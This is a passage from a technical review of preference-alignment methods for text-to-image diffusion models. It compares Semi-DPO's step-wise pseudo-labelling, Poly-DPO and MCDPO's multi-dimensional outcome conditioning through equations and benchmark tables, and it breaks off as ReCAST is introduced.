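Semi-DPO first filters the Pick-a-Pic pairs by rating both images in each pair with five scorers: PickScore, HPSv2, CLIPScore, the LAION aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. A pair keeps its human label only if all five rate the human's choice higher. Liu and colleagues report on their project page that this leaves 176,999 of 851,293 pairs, or about 21 per cent. They set aside 3,992 of these for validation and train on the other 173,007. The 674,294 pairs that fail the filter lose their labels.

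The cat-and-dog pair would probably be among them, because a pair is included if even one scorer disagrees. CLIPScore should be higher for A, which matches the prompt better, but the aesthetic predictor may well score B higher for its cleaner limbs.

The filter detects conflicts between dimensions only indirectly. Three of the five scorers rate overall preference, and none rates detail alone. When PickScore's ranking differs from a label, the cause may be a careless click, an unusual taste or an error by PickScore. The unlabelled set therefore contains conflicting pairs, mislabelled pairs and correctly labelled pairs that a scorer got wrong.

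The five scorers also overlap in what they measure. If they were independent and each agreed with 60 per cent of the labels, only 8 per cent of pairs would pass. *ViPO* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with Semi-DPO, reports that these five scorers agree with one another on 20.79 per cent of pairs. Dividing 176,999 by 851,293 gives the same percentage, so the figure probably counts agreement with the human label as well.

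Liu and colleagues also tried smaller committees. The scores below probably describe the first model, before any relabelling:

| Scorers that must agree with the label | HPSv2 | ImageReward | PickScore | MPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore and aesthetic predictor | 0.267 | 0.417 | 21.099 | 10.399 |
| The same, plus HPSv2 | 0.270 | 0.469 | 21.143 | 10.454 |
| The same, plus ImageReward | 0.271 | 0.499 | 21.127 | 10.477 |
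| The same, plus PickScore | 0.273 | 0.563 | 21.153 | 10.554 |

Larger committees gave better results, except that adding ImageReward slightly lowered PickScore. The MPS score matters most because MPS is the only one of these scorers outside the committee. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) describes the MPS training data, which contains 918,315 human choices on 607,541 images, with separate labels for aesthetics, detail, prompt fidelity and overall preference.

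The first row already covers attractiveness and prompt fidelity. The three scorers added after it measure overall preference, so some of the improvement probably comes from removing mistaken labels rather than from removing conflicting pairs.

### The per-step margin as a classifier

To relabel the other pairs, Semi-DPO needs a model that can compare two noisy images at any step. SPO and LPO train a separate network for this. Liu and colleagues point out that Diffusion-DPO already trains such a model as a by-product.

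Take two images without a label, A and B, and let $m_t$ be the per-step margin with A in the winner's place. Swapping the images changes only the sign of $m_t$. If $z$ is 1 when A wins and 0 when B wins, the Diffusion-DPO loss at step $t$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_t=-z\log\sigma(m_t)-(1-z)\log\big(1-\sigma(m_t)\big)$$

This is the standard loss for a two-way classifier, with $\sigma(m_t)$ as the predicted probability that A wins. Pham and colleagues rewrite the loss in the same way for DeDPO. Training on preference pairs therefore teaches the diffusion model to classify pairs at every noise level. The sign of $m_t$ indicates which image the model predicts will win, and its size serves as the model's confidence.

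The full procedure is as follows:

1. Train a first model with Diffusion-DPO on the 173,007 clean pairs.
2. Use this model to compute the margin for the unlabelled pairs at different steps. The sign of the margin gives the winner at that step, called a pseudo-label because no person supplied it.
3. Discard the pseudo-label if the margin is too small. The denoising steps fall into several intervals, each with its own threshold.
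4. Train again, using the human labels on the clean pairs and the surviving pseudo-labels on the others.
5. Update the thresholds and repeat from step 2 with the new model.

The loss on the unlabelled pairs is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlabelled}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big(|m_t^{\text{old}}|>\tau_j\big)\cdot\big(-\log\sigma(s\,m_t)\big)\Big],\qquad s=\operatorname{sign}\big(m_t^{\text{old}}\big)$$

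where $m_t^{\text{old}}$ is the margin under the previous round's model, $\tau_j$ is the threshold for the interval that contains step $t$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the margin is large enough and 0 otherwise. The original human label appears nowhere in this formula.

Kang and colleagues found that the margins are smaller and less accurate at early steps, so separate thresholds are necessary. A single threshold high enough for the late steps could remove most of the early labels.

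### A at early steps, B at late ones

Suppose the first model gives the following margins for A over B. The numbers are invented, with smaller margins at early steps:

| Steps | Margin of A over B | Threshold | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | +0.3 | 0.2 | A wins |
| Middle | −0.1 | 0.4 | None |
| Late | −1.1 | 0.8 | B wins |

The late margin might arise because the winner's limbs are at least as well drawn as the loser's in nearly all the clean pairs, so the first model has become better at denoising intact limbs. At a late step, its error might have fallen from 0.100 to 0.087 on B, but only from 0.100 to 0.098 on A, which has the merged leg. With a scale factor of 100, the margin of A over B would be $100\times(0.002-0.013)=-1.1$.

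In the next round, training moves the model towards A's layout at early steps and B's detail at late steps, and skips the pair at the steps in between. Copying, discounting or filtering the human label can't teach the model both A's layout and B's detail.

Giving the whole pair one new label would not have worked either. If the three groups of steps count equally, the average margin is −0.3, so B would win at every step and the model would train towards B's worse layout.

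A real model might not produce these margins. A lightly noised image shows its layout as well as its detail, so at late steps the network could detect from the layout that B resembles the losers in its training data, and denoise B badly as a result. Diffusion-DPO's loss rewards this. The late margin would then favour A again, and the merged leg would keep its wrong label.

### Most of the gain comes before any relabelling

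Papernotes gives these results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the prompts of the HPSv2 benchmark. Diffusion-KTO learns from separate good and bad images instead of pairs.

| Model | ImageReward | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | MPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.139 | 0.246 | 20.862 | 12.211 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.339 | 0.259 | 21.308 | 12.739 |
| Diffusion-KTO | 0.690 | 0.284 | 21.454 | 13.016 |
| Semi-DPO, clean pairs only | 0.569 | 0.269 | 21.493 | 13.039 |
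| Semi-DPO, after one round of relabelling | 0.798 | 0.284 | 21.892 | 13.495 |
| Semi-DPO, after two rounds | 0.816 | 0.287 | 21.945 | 13.514 |

Training on only the clean pairs, a fifth of the total, beat Diffusion-DPO on all four measures. Measured by MPS, this step accounts for 64 per cent of Semi-DPO's total gain over the untuned model. The first round of relabelling accounts for another 35 per cent of the gain, and the second for about 1 per cent. The shares for ImageReward are nearly the same.

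So the unlabelled pairs contribute something beyond filtering alone. But MPS is reported here only as a single score, although its training data has separate labels for each dimension, so we can't tell from these results whether relabelling improved detail, prompt fidelity or both.

On GenEval, which measures prompt fidelity and had no part in choosing the data, the gain over Diffusion-DPO is clear for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and small for SDXL:

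| Model | Two objects | Counting | Position | Colours on the right objects | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, Diffusion-DPO | 39.90 | 38.75 | 3.30 | 3.75 | 43.00 |
| SD 1.5, Semi-DPO | 49.75 | 42.19 | 6.00 | 9.25 | 47.31 |
| SDXL, Diffusion-DPO | 82.58 | 49.06 | 13.05 | 18.55 | 58.02 |
| SDXL, InPO | 74.75 | 46.25 | 10.00 | 18.00 | 55.09 |
| SDXL, Semi-DPO | 80.81 | 50.00 | 14.00 | 22.00 | 58.41 |

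Untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 scores 42.34, so Diffusion-DPO barely improved it. Semi-DPO's largest gain on this model is on prompts with two objects, where it is 10 points ahead. On SDXL, Diffusion-DPO is slightly ahead on those prompts, and Semi-DPO leads by only 0.4 points overall.

T2I-CompBench++, a larger version of T2I-CompBench, gives a less favourable picture of SDXL:

| What the prompts test | Diffusion-DPO | Semi-DPO |
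|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.694 | 0.662 |
| Shape | 0.531 | 0.508 |
| Texture | 0.613 | 0.573 |
| Position in the image | 0.215 | 0.213 |
| Position in depth | 0.369 | 0.372 |
| Number of objects | 0.530 | 0.541 |
| Complex prompts | 0.353 | 0.373 |

Diffusion-DPO scores higher than Semi-DPO on four of the seven tests. Its lead is largest on colour, shape and texture, which test whether each object has the qualities the prompt gives it. Semi-DPO scores higher on complex prompts and slightly higher on counting and depth.

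On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Semi-DPO improved all seven scores over the untuned model. It beat InPO on shape, position in the image and counting, but did worse on colour. Relabelling may be less useful on SDXL because SDXL already gains more from the original labels. Diffusion-DPO raised SDXL's GenEval score by 2.4 points, compared with 0.7 for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

### Do the labels need to differ between steps?

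The first round of relabelling adds as many as 674,294 pairs to the training data, replaces some mistaken labels, gives the model more training and allows the winner to differ between steps. Any of these changes could explain the improvement. The two ablations on Liu and colleagues' project page vary the number of rounds and the size of the committee, so they don't separate these explanations.

A direct test would be to average each pair's margins over all steps, give the pair a single new label, and keep the rest of the procedure the same. If the results were just as good, Semi-DPO would mainly be a way to correct bad labels, and whether layout or detail forms first would matter little.

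Meanwhile, a simpler method that keeps one human label per pair gives some indirect evidence. Li and colleagues call it Poly-DPO. It adds one term to the Diffusion-DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_t=-\log\sigma(m_t)+\alpha\,\big(1-\sigma(m_t)\big)$$

The strength of the gradient changes from $1-p$ to $(1-p)(1+\alpha p)$, where $p=\sigma(m_t)$ is the probability that the model gives to the labelled winner. On Pick-a-Pic, $\alpha=8$ worked best.

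If the model gives A a 25 per cent chance of beating B at a late step, ordinary DPO pushes towards A 1.5 times as hard as it would if the model were undecided. Poly-DPO pushes 0.9 times as hard as it would if the model were undecided. It therefore gives relatively less weight to labels that the model gives a low probability, but unlike Semi-DPO it never reverses them.

The two papers report the same baseline scores on the same benchmark prompts, so their results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 are comparable. The table also includes GenEval for SDXL:

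| Method | ImageReward | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | Aesthetic score | GenEval, SD 1.5 | GenEval, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-DPO | 0.816 | 0.287 | 21.95 | 5.90 | 47.31 | 58.41 |
| Poly-DPO | 0.716 | 0.285 | 21.87 | 5.83 | 49.87 | 60.34 |

Semi-DPO leads on the first four measures, which all come from scorers in its committee, and Poly-DPO leads on GenEval for both models. Poly-DPO's lead is clearest on prompts that give each object its own colour, where it scores 31 on SDXL and Semi-DPO scores 22. A large gain in prompt fidelity therefore doesn't require reversing labels step by step, though doing so could still help if combined with Poly-DPO's weighting.

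Better data may also make these corrections less important. Li and colleagues built a dataset of a million image pairs from newer generators, with 200,000 pairs for each of five categories, including aesthetics, prompt fidelity and composition. A vision-language model labelled the pairs. In a check, it agreed with the majority vote of human raters on 84 per cent of pairs, compared with 75 per cent for the average rater.

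When they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on this dataset, the best value of $\alpha$ was about zero, which is ordinary Diffusion-DPO. The model scored 0.54 on GenEval, compared with 0.47 for Semi-DPO with Pick-a-Pic. Fine-tuning on the new winners alone reached only 0.46, so most of the gain came from comparing the pairs. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, most of the gain came from imitation, which raised the score from 0.69 to 0.80. Preference training added another 0.03.

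### What the early labels track

Semi-DPO's account of the cat and the dog holds only if the margin follows layout at early denoising steps and detail at late ones. Liu and colleagues report that the accuracy of the pseudo-labels varies across steps, so they use several thresholds. But accuracy on pairs with a known overall winner can't show whether the margin shifts from layout to detail, because in these clean pairs the same image should win at every step. Relabelling matters most for pairs in which the winner should change.

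The dataset behind MPS has human labels for separate dimensions, which would allow a better test. One could take pairs in which one image wins on prompt fidelity and the other on detail, compute the margin at each step, and check which label it matches. Prompt fidelity is not quite the same as layout, but the margins at early steps should match the fidelity label more often than those at late steps.

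Evidence from related models gives some reason to doubt the model's labels for early steps. Kang and colleagues found that the margin agreed with the human label in at most about 65 per cent of pairs at the best steps, and less often at early ones. Their model was a variant of Diffusion-DPO trained on all the labels, so Semi-DPO's first model could be more accurate. Semi-DPO also needs some disagreement with the human label, since that label is wrong for some steps of a conflicting pair. However, people often choose an image for its layout or its match with the prompt, so early margins that followed layout well should agree with many of those choices.

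*SIPO* (Yang, 2026) reports a similar weakness in Diffusion-DPO, where early steps produce noisy gradients and the middle and late steps are more useful for training.

This could limit what Semi-DPO learns about composition. If the thresholds at early steps are high, few labels are kept there, and the model learns mostly about detail from conflicting pairs. Lowering the thresholds keeps more labels, but more of them are wrong. LPO's results at early steps suggest that reliable labels there would be useful.

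### When the model confirms its own errors

A model trained on its own labels can reinforce its mistakes. Suppose all five scorers tend to give more saturated images higher scores. Winners in the clean set will then tend to be more saturated than losers, and the first model will learn to score saturated images higher too. It may label the more saturated image in an unlabelled pair as the winner even if a person chose the other one. Training on that label widens the margin, so the same mistake passes the threshold more easily in the next round.

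The threshold doesn't prevent this, because a large margin can reflect a strong bias as well as good evidence. The main safeguard is the anchor loss, which is the ordinary Diffusion-DPO loss on the clean pairs. Every round adds it to the loss on the pseudo-labels:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlabelled}}$$

If each term is an average over its own set, the 173,007 clean pairs together have as much weight as the 674,294 others, so each clean pair counts about four times as much as each other pair. The thresholds then remove some of the pseudo-labels, which shifts the balance further towards the human labels. If the model starts to contradict the clean pairs, the anchor loss rises and pushes the model back towards agreeing with them.

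In the example of saturated colours, though, the clean pairs have the same bias as the model. Favouring saturation helps the model rank them correctly, so the anchor loss does not penalise the bias. The anchor is more effective against mistakes that the model picks up during relabelling than against those that came from the committee.

Semi-DPO does not correct for machine bias as DeDPO does, and it could not simply borrow DeDPO's correction. The clean set contains only the pairs on which five scorers agreed with the human, so it is not a random sample. The first model has also trained on those pairs, so it will usually agree with their labels. Pham and colleagues call this problem "double-dipping". The measured error shrinks towards zero, and so does the correction, even if the model is often wrong on other pairs.

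The aims also differ. DeDPO treats human labels as the standard, whereas Liu and colleagues think many of them are the problem. Semi-DPO discards human labels that contradict a scorer, whether they are mistakes or reflect information the scorer doesn't have, such as what the user had in mind when writing the prompt.

The second round adds only a small gain, which suggests that the process stabilizes quickly. This is weaker evidence that the new labels are accurate, since a model that kept repeating the same mistakes would also stabilize. Having people judge a sample of the relabelled pairs, one dimension at a time, would be a stronger check of accuracy.

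## MCDPO: telling the model which dimensions each image won

Semi-DPO drops the human label from a conflicting pair and uses a model to pick a new winner at each step. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) keeps the label and adds a record of which image won on each dimension. Its method, Multi-reward Conditional DPO (MCDPO), feeds this record to the diffusion model as an extra input alongside the prompt. Training can then treat image A, which has a good layout but a merged leg, as winning on prompt fidelity and losing on looks. To generate an image, the user sets this input to a win on every dimension.

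### How one reward unlearns the loser's strengths

Jang and colleagues write the single reward in the Bradley–Terry model as a weighted sum over dimensions:

$$r(c,x)=\sum_i w_i\,r_i(c,x)$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward on dimension $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. The scoring rule from the SPO example counts layout twice and detail once. Suppose A scores 3 on layout and 1 on detail, while B scores 1 on layout and 3 on detail. A leads by $2\times(3-1)+(1-3)=2$, which gives it an 88 per cent chance of winning. When B loses, DPO lowers the probability of everything in it, so the model unlearns B's cleaner detail. Jang and colleagues call this a reward conflict.

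The damage comes from the opposing updates that conflicting pairs produce, not from the weighted sum. Detail has a positive weight in the sum, so a model that had learned this reward perfectly would draw clean detail. *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* reports that attaching quality scores to preference pairs reduces unlearning in language models too.

Across the training pairs, the human label correlates at 0.26 with PickScore, 0.13 with CLIPScore, 0.10 with HPSv2 and only 0.01 with the aesthetic predictor. Jang and colleagues go too far in concluding that human preference provides no signal for aesthetics, since Diffusion-DPO raised the aesthetic score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 using these same labels.

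### The outcome vector

MCDPO compares the two images on five axes: the human label, the LAION aesthetic predictor, CLIPScore, HPSv2 and PickScore. The outcome vector has one entry for each axis:

$$\gamma_i(x,y)=\operatorname{sign}\big(r_i(x)-r_i(y)\big)$$

An entry is 1 if image $x$ beats $y$ on that axis, −1 if it loses and 0 if they tie. For the four scorers, the program sorts scores into 100 bins and treats two images in the same bin as tied. The number of bins had little effect on the average win rate, which was 81.2 per cent with 10 bins, 82.0 with 50 and 81.9 with 100.

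With the scores from the voting example, where only the aesthetic predictor preferred B, the vectors for the cat and the dog are:

| | Human label | Aesthetic predictor | CLIPScore | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma(A,B)$ | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\gamma(B,A)$ | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A's leads on HPSv2 and PickScore were small, so those entries could also be ties. No axis measures detail alone, so B's cleaner limbs count only if they raise its score from the aesthetic predictor.

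### The disentangled objective

Jang and colleagues then put the outcomes into the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$p(x^w\succ x^l\mid c,\gamma)=\sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i\,\gamma_i\,\big[r_i(c,x^w)-r_i(c,x^l)\big]\Big)$$

Each $\gamma_i$ has the same sign as the difference it multiplies, so no term can be negative. In the example with layout and detail, the sum changes from $4-2=2$ to $4+2=6$, and the probability rises from 88 to 99.8 per cent. The formula now compares how well each image fits the description "wins on layout, loses on detail", rather than the overall quality of the two images, and A clearly fits that description better.

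A direct implementation would need a separate model for each dimension, or one network that runs once per dimension at every update. MCDPO gives a single network the whole vector at once and defines a reward that depends on it:

$$r_\theta(x,c,\gamma)=\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x\mid c,\gamma)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)}+\beta\log Z(c,\gamma)$$

As in ordinary DPO, the last term cancels when one compares two images.

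Jang and colleagues argue that this network should recover the dimensions separately. They say that for any fixed vector, training is ordinary DPO with the reward $\sum_i w_i\gamma_i r_i$, and DPO's optimal model has exactly the reward that produced the labels.

The argument has a gap, because DPO's guarantee assumes that the weaker image sometimes wins. How often it wins indicates how large the difference in reward is. Here the vector determines the winner with certainty, so the data contain no information about the weights. Among pairs with the same vector as A and B, a reward based only on CLIPScore would rank every pair correctly, and so would one that favoured the less attractive image. The objective therefore allows the network to separate the dimensions without requiring it to.

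### Swapping the winner and the loser

The final loss uses each pair twice, once with the vector for each image:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[&\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w\mid c,\gamma^{wl})}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w\mid c)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l\mid c,\gamma^{wl})}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l\mid c)}\Big)\\&+\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l\mid c,\gamma^{lw})}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l\mid c)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w\mid c,\gamma^{lw})}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w\mid c)}\Big)\Big]\end{aligned}$$

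where $\gamma^{wl}=\gamma(x^w,x^l)$ and $\gamma^{lw}=\gamma(x^l,x^w)$. In practice, the logarithms become noise-prediction errors at one random step, as in Diffusion-DPO.

Exchanging $w$ and $l$ everywhere swaps the two terms, so their sum stays the same. The loss therefore does not depend on which image is called the "winner", and the human label affects it only through one entry of the vector. If the user had picked B, the first entry of A's vector would be −1 instead of 1, and the other four would not change. In Diffusion-DPO, picking B by mistake would reverse the whole update.

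The symmetry also means the network can learn nothing from a pair unless it uses the vector. If it favours A over B by the same amount $h$ under both vectors, the loss is $-\log\sigma(h)-\log\sigma(-h)$, which is lowest at $h=0$, where training began.

### Feeding the vector to the network

MCDPO writes the vector out in words, such as "win lose win win win", and passes them through the text encoder. The encoded words enter the network through a second set of cross-attention layers, alongside the prompt's. For dimensions such as CLIPScore, the meaning of a win depends on the prompt and the picture, so an extra module first combines the outcome words with both. Without this module, the win rate on CLIPScore fell from 57.6 to 45.8 per cent, while the aesthetic win rate barely changed.

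The new layers have no effect at first, so the two halves of the loss push the original weights in opposite directions and cancel out. Jang and colleagues therefore first freeze the original network and train only the new layers, which receive the per-dimension outcomes of winning images and help denoise them. Skipping this stage reduced the average win rate from 81.1 to 60.5 per cent.

The vector is the same at every denoising step, but the network also receives the timestep, so it can learn what each entry implies at each noise level. A win on CLIPScore could influence the layout at early steps, and a win on aesthetics could influence the limbs at late ones. Semi-DPO must choose a winner for each step, but MCDPO can in principle use A's layout and B's detail without doing so. It can't learn this from A and B alone, because A's merged leg comes with four wins and one loss, and nothing in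 the pair links the leg to the loss. The model has to learn that link from many pairs with different combinations of outcomes.

### Why easy dimensions crowd out hard ones

The network can often tell two images apart using a single entry of the vector. If attractiveness is the easiest difference to detect, the network learns to use the aesthetic entry first. The loss then becomes small, so the other entries receive little training. Jang and colleagues call this gradient domination.

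Suppose the aesthetic entry contributes 3 to the margin on a typical pair and CLIPScore contributes 0.2. The strength of the update is then $1-\sigma(3.2)=0.04$, so the network has almost stopped learning from the pair even though it has hardly learned to use CLIPScore. Without the aesthetic entry, the strength would be $1-\sigma(0.2)=0.45$, about eleven times as great.

MCDPO creates such cases by randomly setting entries to 0 during training, a technique called dimensional reward dropout. It drops the CLIPScore entry 15 per cent of the time and the other three scorers' entries 20 per cent of the time, but never the human label. In the example, dropping the aesthetic entry in a fifth of updates would triple the average push on CLIPScore, from 0.04 to 0.12.

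The table shows how often Stable Diffusion 1.5 beat its untuned version, in per cent:

| | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | HPSv2 | PickScore | ImageReward | MPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCDPO | 91.8 | 57.6 | 93.4 | 86.2 | 83.0 | 76.7 |
| Without dropout | 96.0 | 49.2 | 92.2 | 87.2 | 79.2 | 77.1 |

Without dropout, the model's images improve even more in appearance, but they score no better on CLIPScore than the untuned model's. Varying the dropout rate for CLIPScore itself between 0 and 20 per cent had little effect on the CLIPScore win rate, which stayed between 57.2 and 57.8. This fits the explanation above that CLIPScore benefits from dropping the other entries.

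Crowding out may not be the whole explanation, because pursuing attractiveness can also make images less faithful to the prompt. *MIRO* (Dufour, Degeorge and colleagues, 2025) gives a model scores from several reward models as an input from the start of pretraining. A version given only the aesthetic score had no other reward to crowd out, yet it reached 33 on GenEval, compared with 52 for a model given no scores.

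### Choosing the dimensions at generation time

Because the outcomes are an input, the user can change them without retraining. MCDPO does this with classifier-free guidance, which normally exaggerates the difference between the network's predictions with and without the prompt. Here it also exaggerates the difference between winning and losing:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\gamma^{l})+\lambda\Big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c,\gamma^{w})-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\gamma^{l})\Big]$$

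The vector $\gamma^w$ contains the requested wins, $\gamma^l$ contains the corresponding losses, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the steering. Jiang and colleagues steer in a similar way but fine-tune two separate networks, one on winning images and one on losing images. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and Zou, 2026) instead trains one model per objective and combines the models' predictions at each step, with weights the user can set.

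Jang and colleagues requested a win on one axis at a time from the same trained model. The win rates over the untuned model were:

| Requested win | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human label | 79.0 | 55.2 | 83.2 | 78.6 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 95.8 | 49.2 | 79.0 | 77.4 |
| CLIPScore | 76.6 | 59.0 | 85.0 | 76.4 |
| HPSv2 | 79.4 | 59.0 | 85.6 | 77.0 |
| PickScore | 79.0 | 57.6 | 85.0 | 78.2 |
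| All five | 91.8 | 57.6 | 93.4 | 86.2 |

The aesthetic request clearly works as a separate control. It raises the aesthetic score far more than any other single request does, and lowers CLIPScore by up to 10 points. The effects of the other four requests are hard to tell apart. Asking for HPSv2 improves CLIPScore exactly as much as asking for CLIPScore does, and asking for PickScore gives a slightly lower PickScore than asking for the human label. Even when the user asks only for CLIPScore, the aesthetic score is higher than the untuned model's in 76.6 per cent of cases, so a large part of the improvement does not depend on what the user asks for. These results support Jang and colleagues' description of the dimensions as independently controllable only for attractiveness and, more weakly, prompt fidelity.

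A second test used the network to predict which image in a pair had won on a given axis. MCDPO was right 66.2 per cent of the time for aesthetics, 59.4 for CLIPScore and 58.7 for the human label. Separate models for each axis scored 67.1, 59.9 and 57.8. One network can therefore replace five, although neither approach is very accurate, since guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

### Asking for aesthetics only in the last 25 steps

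Jang and colleagues added the requests one by one, and the conflict between looks and prompt fidelity appeared when they added the one for aesthetics. With wins requested on the human label and PickScore, the model's win rates were 81.5 per cent on the aesthetic score and 57.2 per cent on CLIPScore. Adding the aesthetic request raised the first to 94.8 per cent and lowered the second to 49.1 per cent. Adding the requests for HPSv2 and CLIPScore then brought the CLIPScore win rate back up to 57.6 per cent.

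The user can also change the request partway through generation. Because the layout forms early, Jang and colleagues set the aesthetic entry to a tie for the first 25 of 50 steps and to a win for the last 25, while keeping the other four entries set to a win throughout. The win rate on CLIPScore rose from 57.6 to 59.6 per cent, and the aesthetic win rate fell from 91.9 to 90.6. The average over all six scorers stayed at 81.5.

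Half the aesthetic steering thus gives almost all of the aesthetic gain. This agrees with the editing experiments, in which style changes appeared in the middle steps and not at the start. The benefit for prompt fidelity is less certain, because with a few hundred prompts a win rate near 58 per cent has a standard error of about 2 points, and Jiang and colleagues count 424 prompts in the Pick-a-Pic test set. The rise in prompt fidelity could also come from using less aesthetic steering, whatever its timing. Asking for aesthetics in the first 25 steps instead would show whether the timing matters.

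The underlying trade-off does appear on GenEval, a better measure of prompt fidelity. Dufour and colleagues' model accepts a target between 0 and 1 for each reward. When they lowered the aesthetic target from 1 to 0.625 and left the others at 1, the aesthetic score fell from 6.28 to 5.24 and GenEval, which was not one of the rewards, rose from 68 to 75. They kept the target lower throughout generation, though, so the result doesn't show when during generation aesthetics should count. MCDPO switches at step 25, a point chosen by hand, whereas ReCAST, from Chen and colleagues, estimates a schedule for each reward.

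### Filtering conflicts or learning from them

The main comparison gives each method the same amount of data, 18 per cent of Pick-a-Pic, and trains Stable Diffusion 1.5. The average win rates over the untuned model, across six scorers, were:

| Method | Training pairs | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Random | 66.7% |
| DPO | Without conflicts | 78.7% |
| MCDPO | Random | 81.1% |
| DPO | Conflicting only | 59.0% |
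| MCDPO | Conflicting only | 77.0% |

(MCDPO's six individual scores average closer to 81.5, the figure that Jang and colleagues give elsewhere.)

Training ordinary DPO only on pairs without conflicts improves its score by 12 points, and MCDPO scores only 2.4 points higher than that. But the filter that selects these pairs discards 82 per cent of the dataset. MCDPO trains on a random sample whose conflict-free pairs should make up only about 3 per cent of the dataset, so most of its training pairs are ones the filter would discard. With a smaller dataset, filtering would soon leave too few pairs, and MCDPO's advantage would probably grow.

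The last two rows test this directly. Trained only on conflicting pairs, DPO improves slightly on the untuned model, while MCDPO scores 18 points higher than DPO on the same kind of data. In that experiment MCDPO is never trained on a vector with five wins, since a pair with such a vector has no conflict, yet the request at generation time is for five wins. The network must therefore have learned something about individual entries that it can combine in a new way. This is better evidence for disentanglement than the single requests are.

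Part of the advantage may come from the steering, which ordinary DPO can't use because it has no losing condition to steer away from. In a variant that sets the strength of outcome steering separately from that of prompt steering, MCDPO averaged 79.8 per cent at an outcome strength of 7.5 but 74.5 at a strength of 1, which is lower than DPO's average on conflict-free pairs. Jiang and colleagues found that exaggerating the difference between a DPO-tuned model and its original also improves on plain Diffusion-DPO, so a fairer comparison would give the DPO model trained on conflict-free pairs that kind of guidance too.

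MCDPO also does worse on prompt fidelity than DPO trained on conflict-free pairs, winning 57.6 per cent of comparisons by CLIPScore against 62.8. The late aesthetic request narrows the gap to 3.2 points, while requesting CLIPScore alone raises MCDPO's win rate only to 59.0 per cent. A developer who cares mainly about the prompt might therefore prefer to filter out conflicting pairs, at least when there is enough data to filter.

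On SDXL, MCDPO used 3 per cent of the dataset and still beat the Diffusion-DPO baseline on the HPDv2 test prompts, with an average win rate of 72.6 per cent against 62.6. It again did slightly worse on CLIPScore, with a win rate of 54.9 per cent against 55.2. Training took about 32 GPU hours for SDXL, including the first stage, and 16 for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

### Relying on scorers to fill in the vector

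People supply only one entry of the vector. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of the scorers that supply the rest limits the quality of the result. The entries also overlap. PickScore learned from Pick-a-Pic labels, so it partly repeats the human entry, and its scores correlate with those of HPSv2 (0.47) and CLIPScore (0.42). The vector contains roughly three overall judgements, one measure of looks, and one measure of prompt fidelity.

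If the aesthetic predictor does not detect the cat's merged leg and scores A higher than B, A's vector contains five wins. The network then learns to associate merged legs with images that win on every dimension, and MCDPO makes the same mistake as Diffusion-DPO.

To test how much errors matter, Jang and colleagues reversed entries at random. The average win rate was 80.6 per cent with 10 per cent of the entries reversed and 80.7 per cent with 20 per cent reversed. This suggests MCDPO tolerates random mistakes well. The test didn't cover a scorer that makes the same mistake every time, such as one that always overlooks fused limbs.

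Four of the six scorers in the evaluation were also used to fill in the vector for training. ImageReward and MPS were not, and MCDPO wins 83.0 and 76.7 per cent of comparisons on them respectively, so the gains extend beyond the scorers used in training. Human evaluators also ranked the outputs of five versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 100 prompts. MCDPO had the best average rank, 2.14, followed by DSPO, another preference-training method, at 2.90 and Diffusion-DPO at 3.28. MCDPO came first 46.5 per cent of the time and DSPO 13.1 per cent. (The first-place rates for all five versions add up to only 79 per cent, perhaps because of ties.) The evaluators ranked whole images, so the rankings don't show whether they found that MCDPO's images followed the prompts more closely.

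A richer vector would need better sources. For *Beyond Binary Preference*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) worked with painting experts to define 246 pairs of good and bad attributes under seven headings, including composition and colour relations. An automated annotator then marked the attributes of 10,277 paintings, each of which could have both good and bad ones. A similar list for ordinary images could include merged limbs, for which MCDPO has no scorer. The annotator could still have its own biases. Pham and colleagues' correction for machine labels might remove them, but people would have to label a random sample of pairs on every dimension.

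## ReCAST: spreading several rewards over the denoising steps

ReCAST, from Chen and colleagues, estimates a schedule for each reward, whereas MCDPO relies on a switching point chosen by hand. The model generates images during training, and several reward models score them. Developers usually add such scores together with fixed weights and use the same sum at every denoising step. In ReCAST, the user sets how much each reward counts overall, and an estimate made before training determines how that weight is spread over the steps.

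They believe ReCAST is the first training method to give each reward its own schedule, and the closest earlier method seems to support this. Li, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Credit the Right Steps*, multiply a weight for each step by a weight for each reward. They call this a mixture of rewards suited to each step, but the reward weights in their formula don't depend on the step. The mixture therefore stays the same as an image is generated, and only its strength changes. *RewardFlow* (2026) does vary the mixture, with prompt fidelity early and fine spatial detail later, but it steers a pretrained model during generation and doesn't train it.

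### DiffusionNFT

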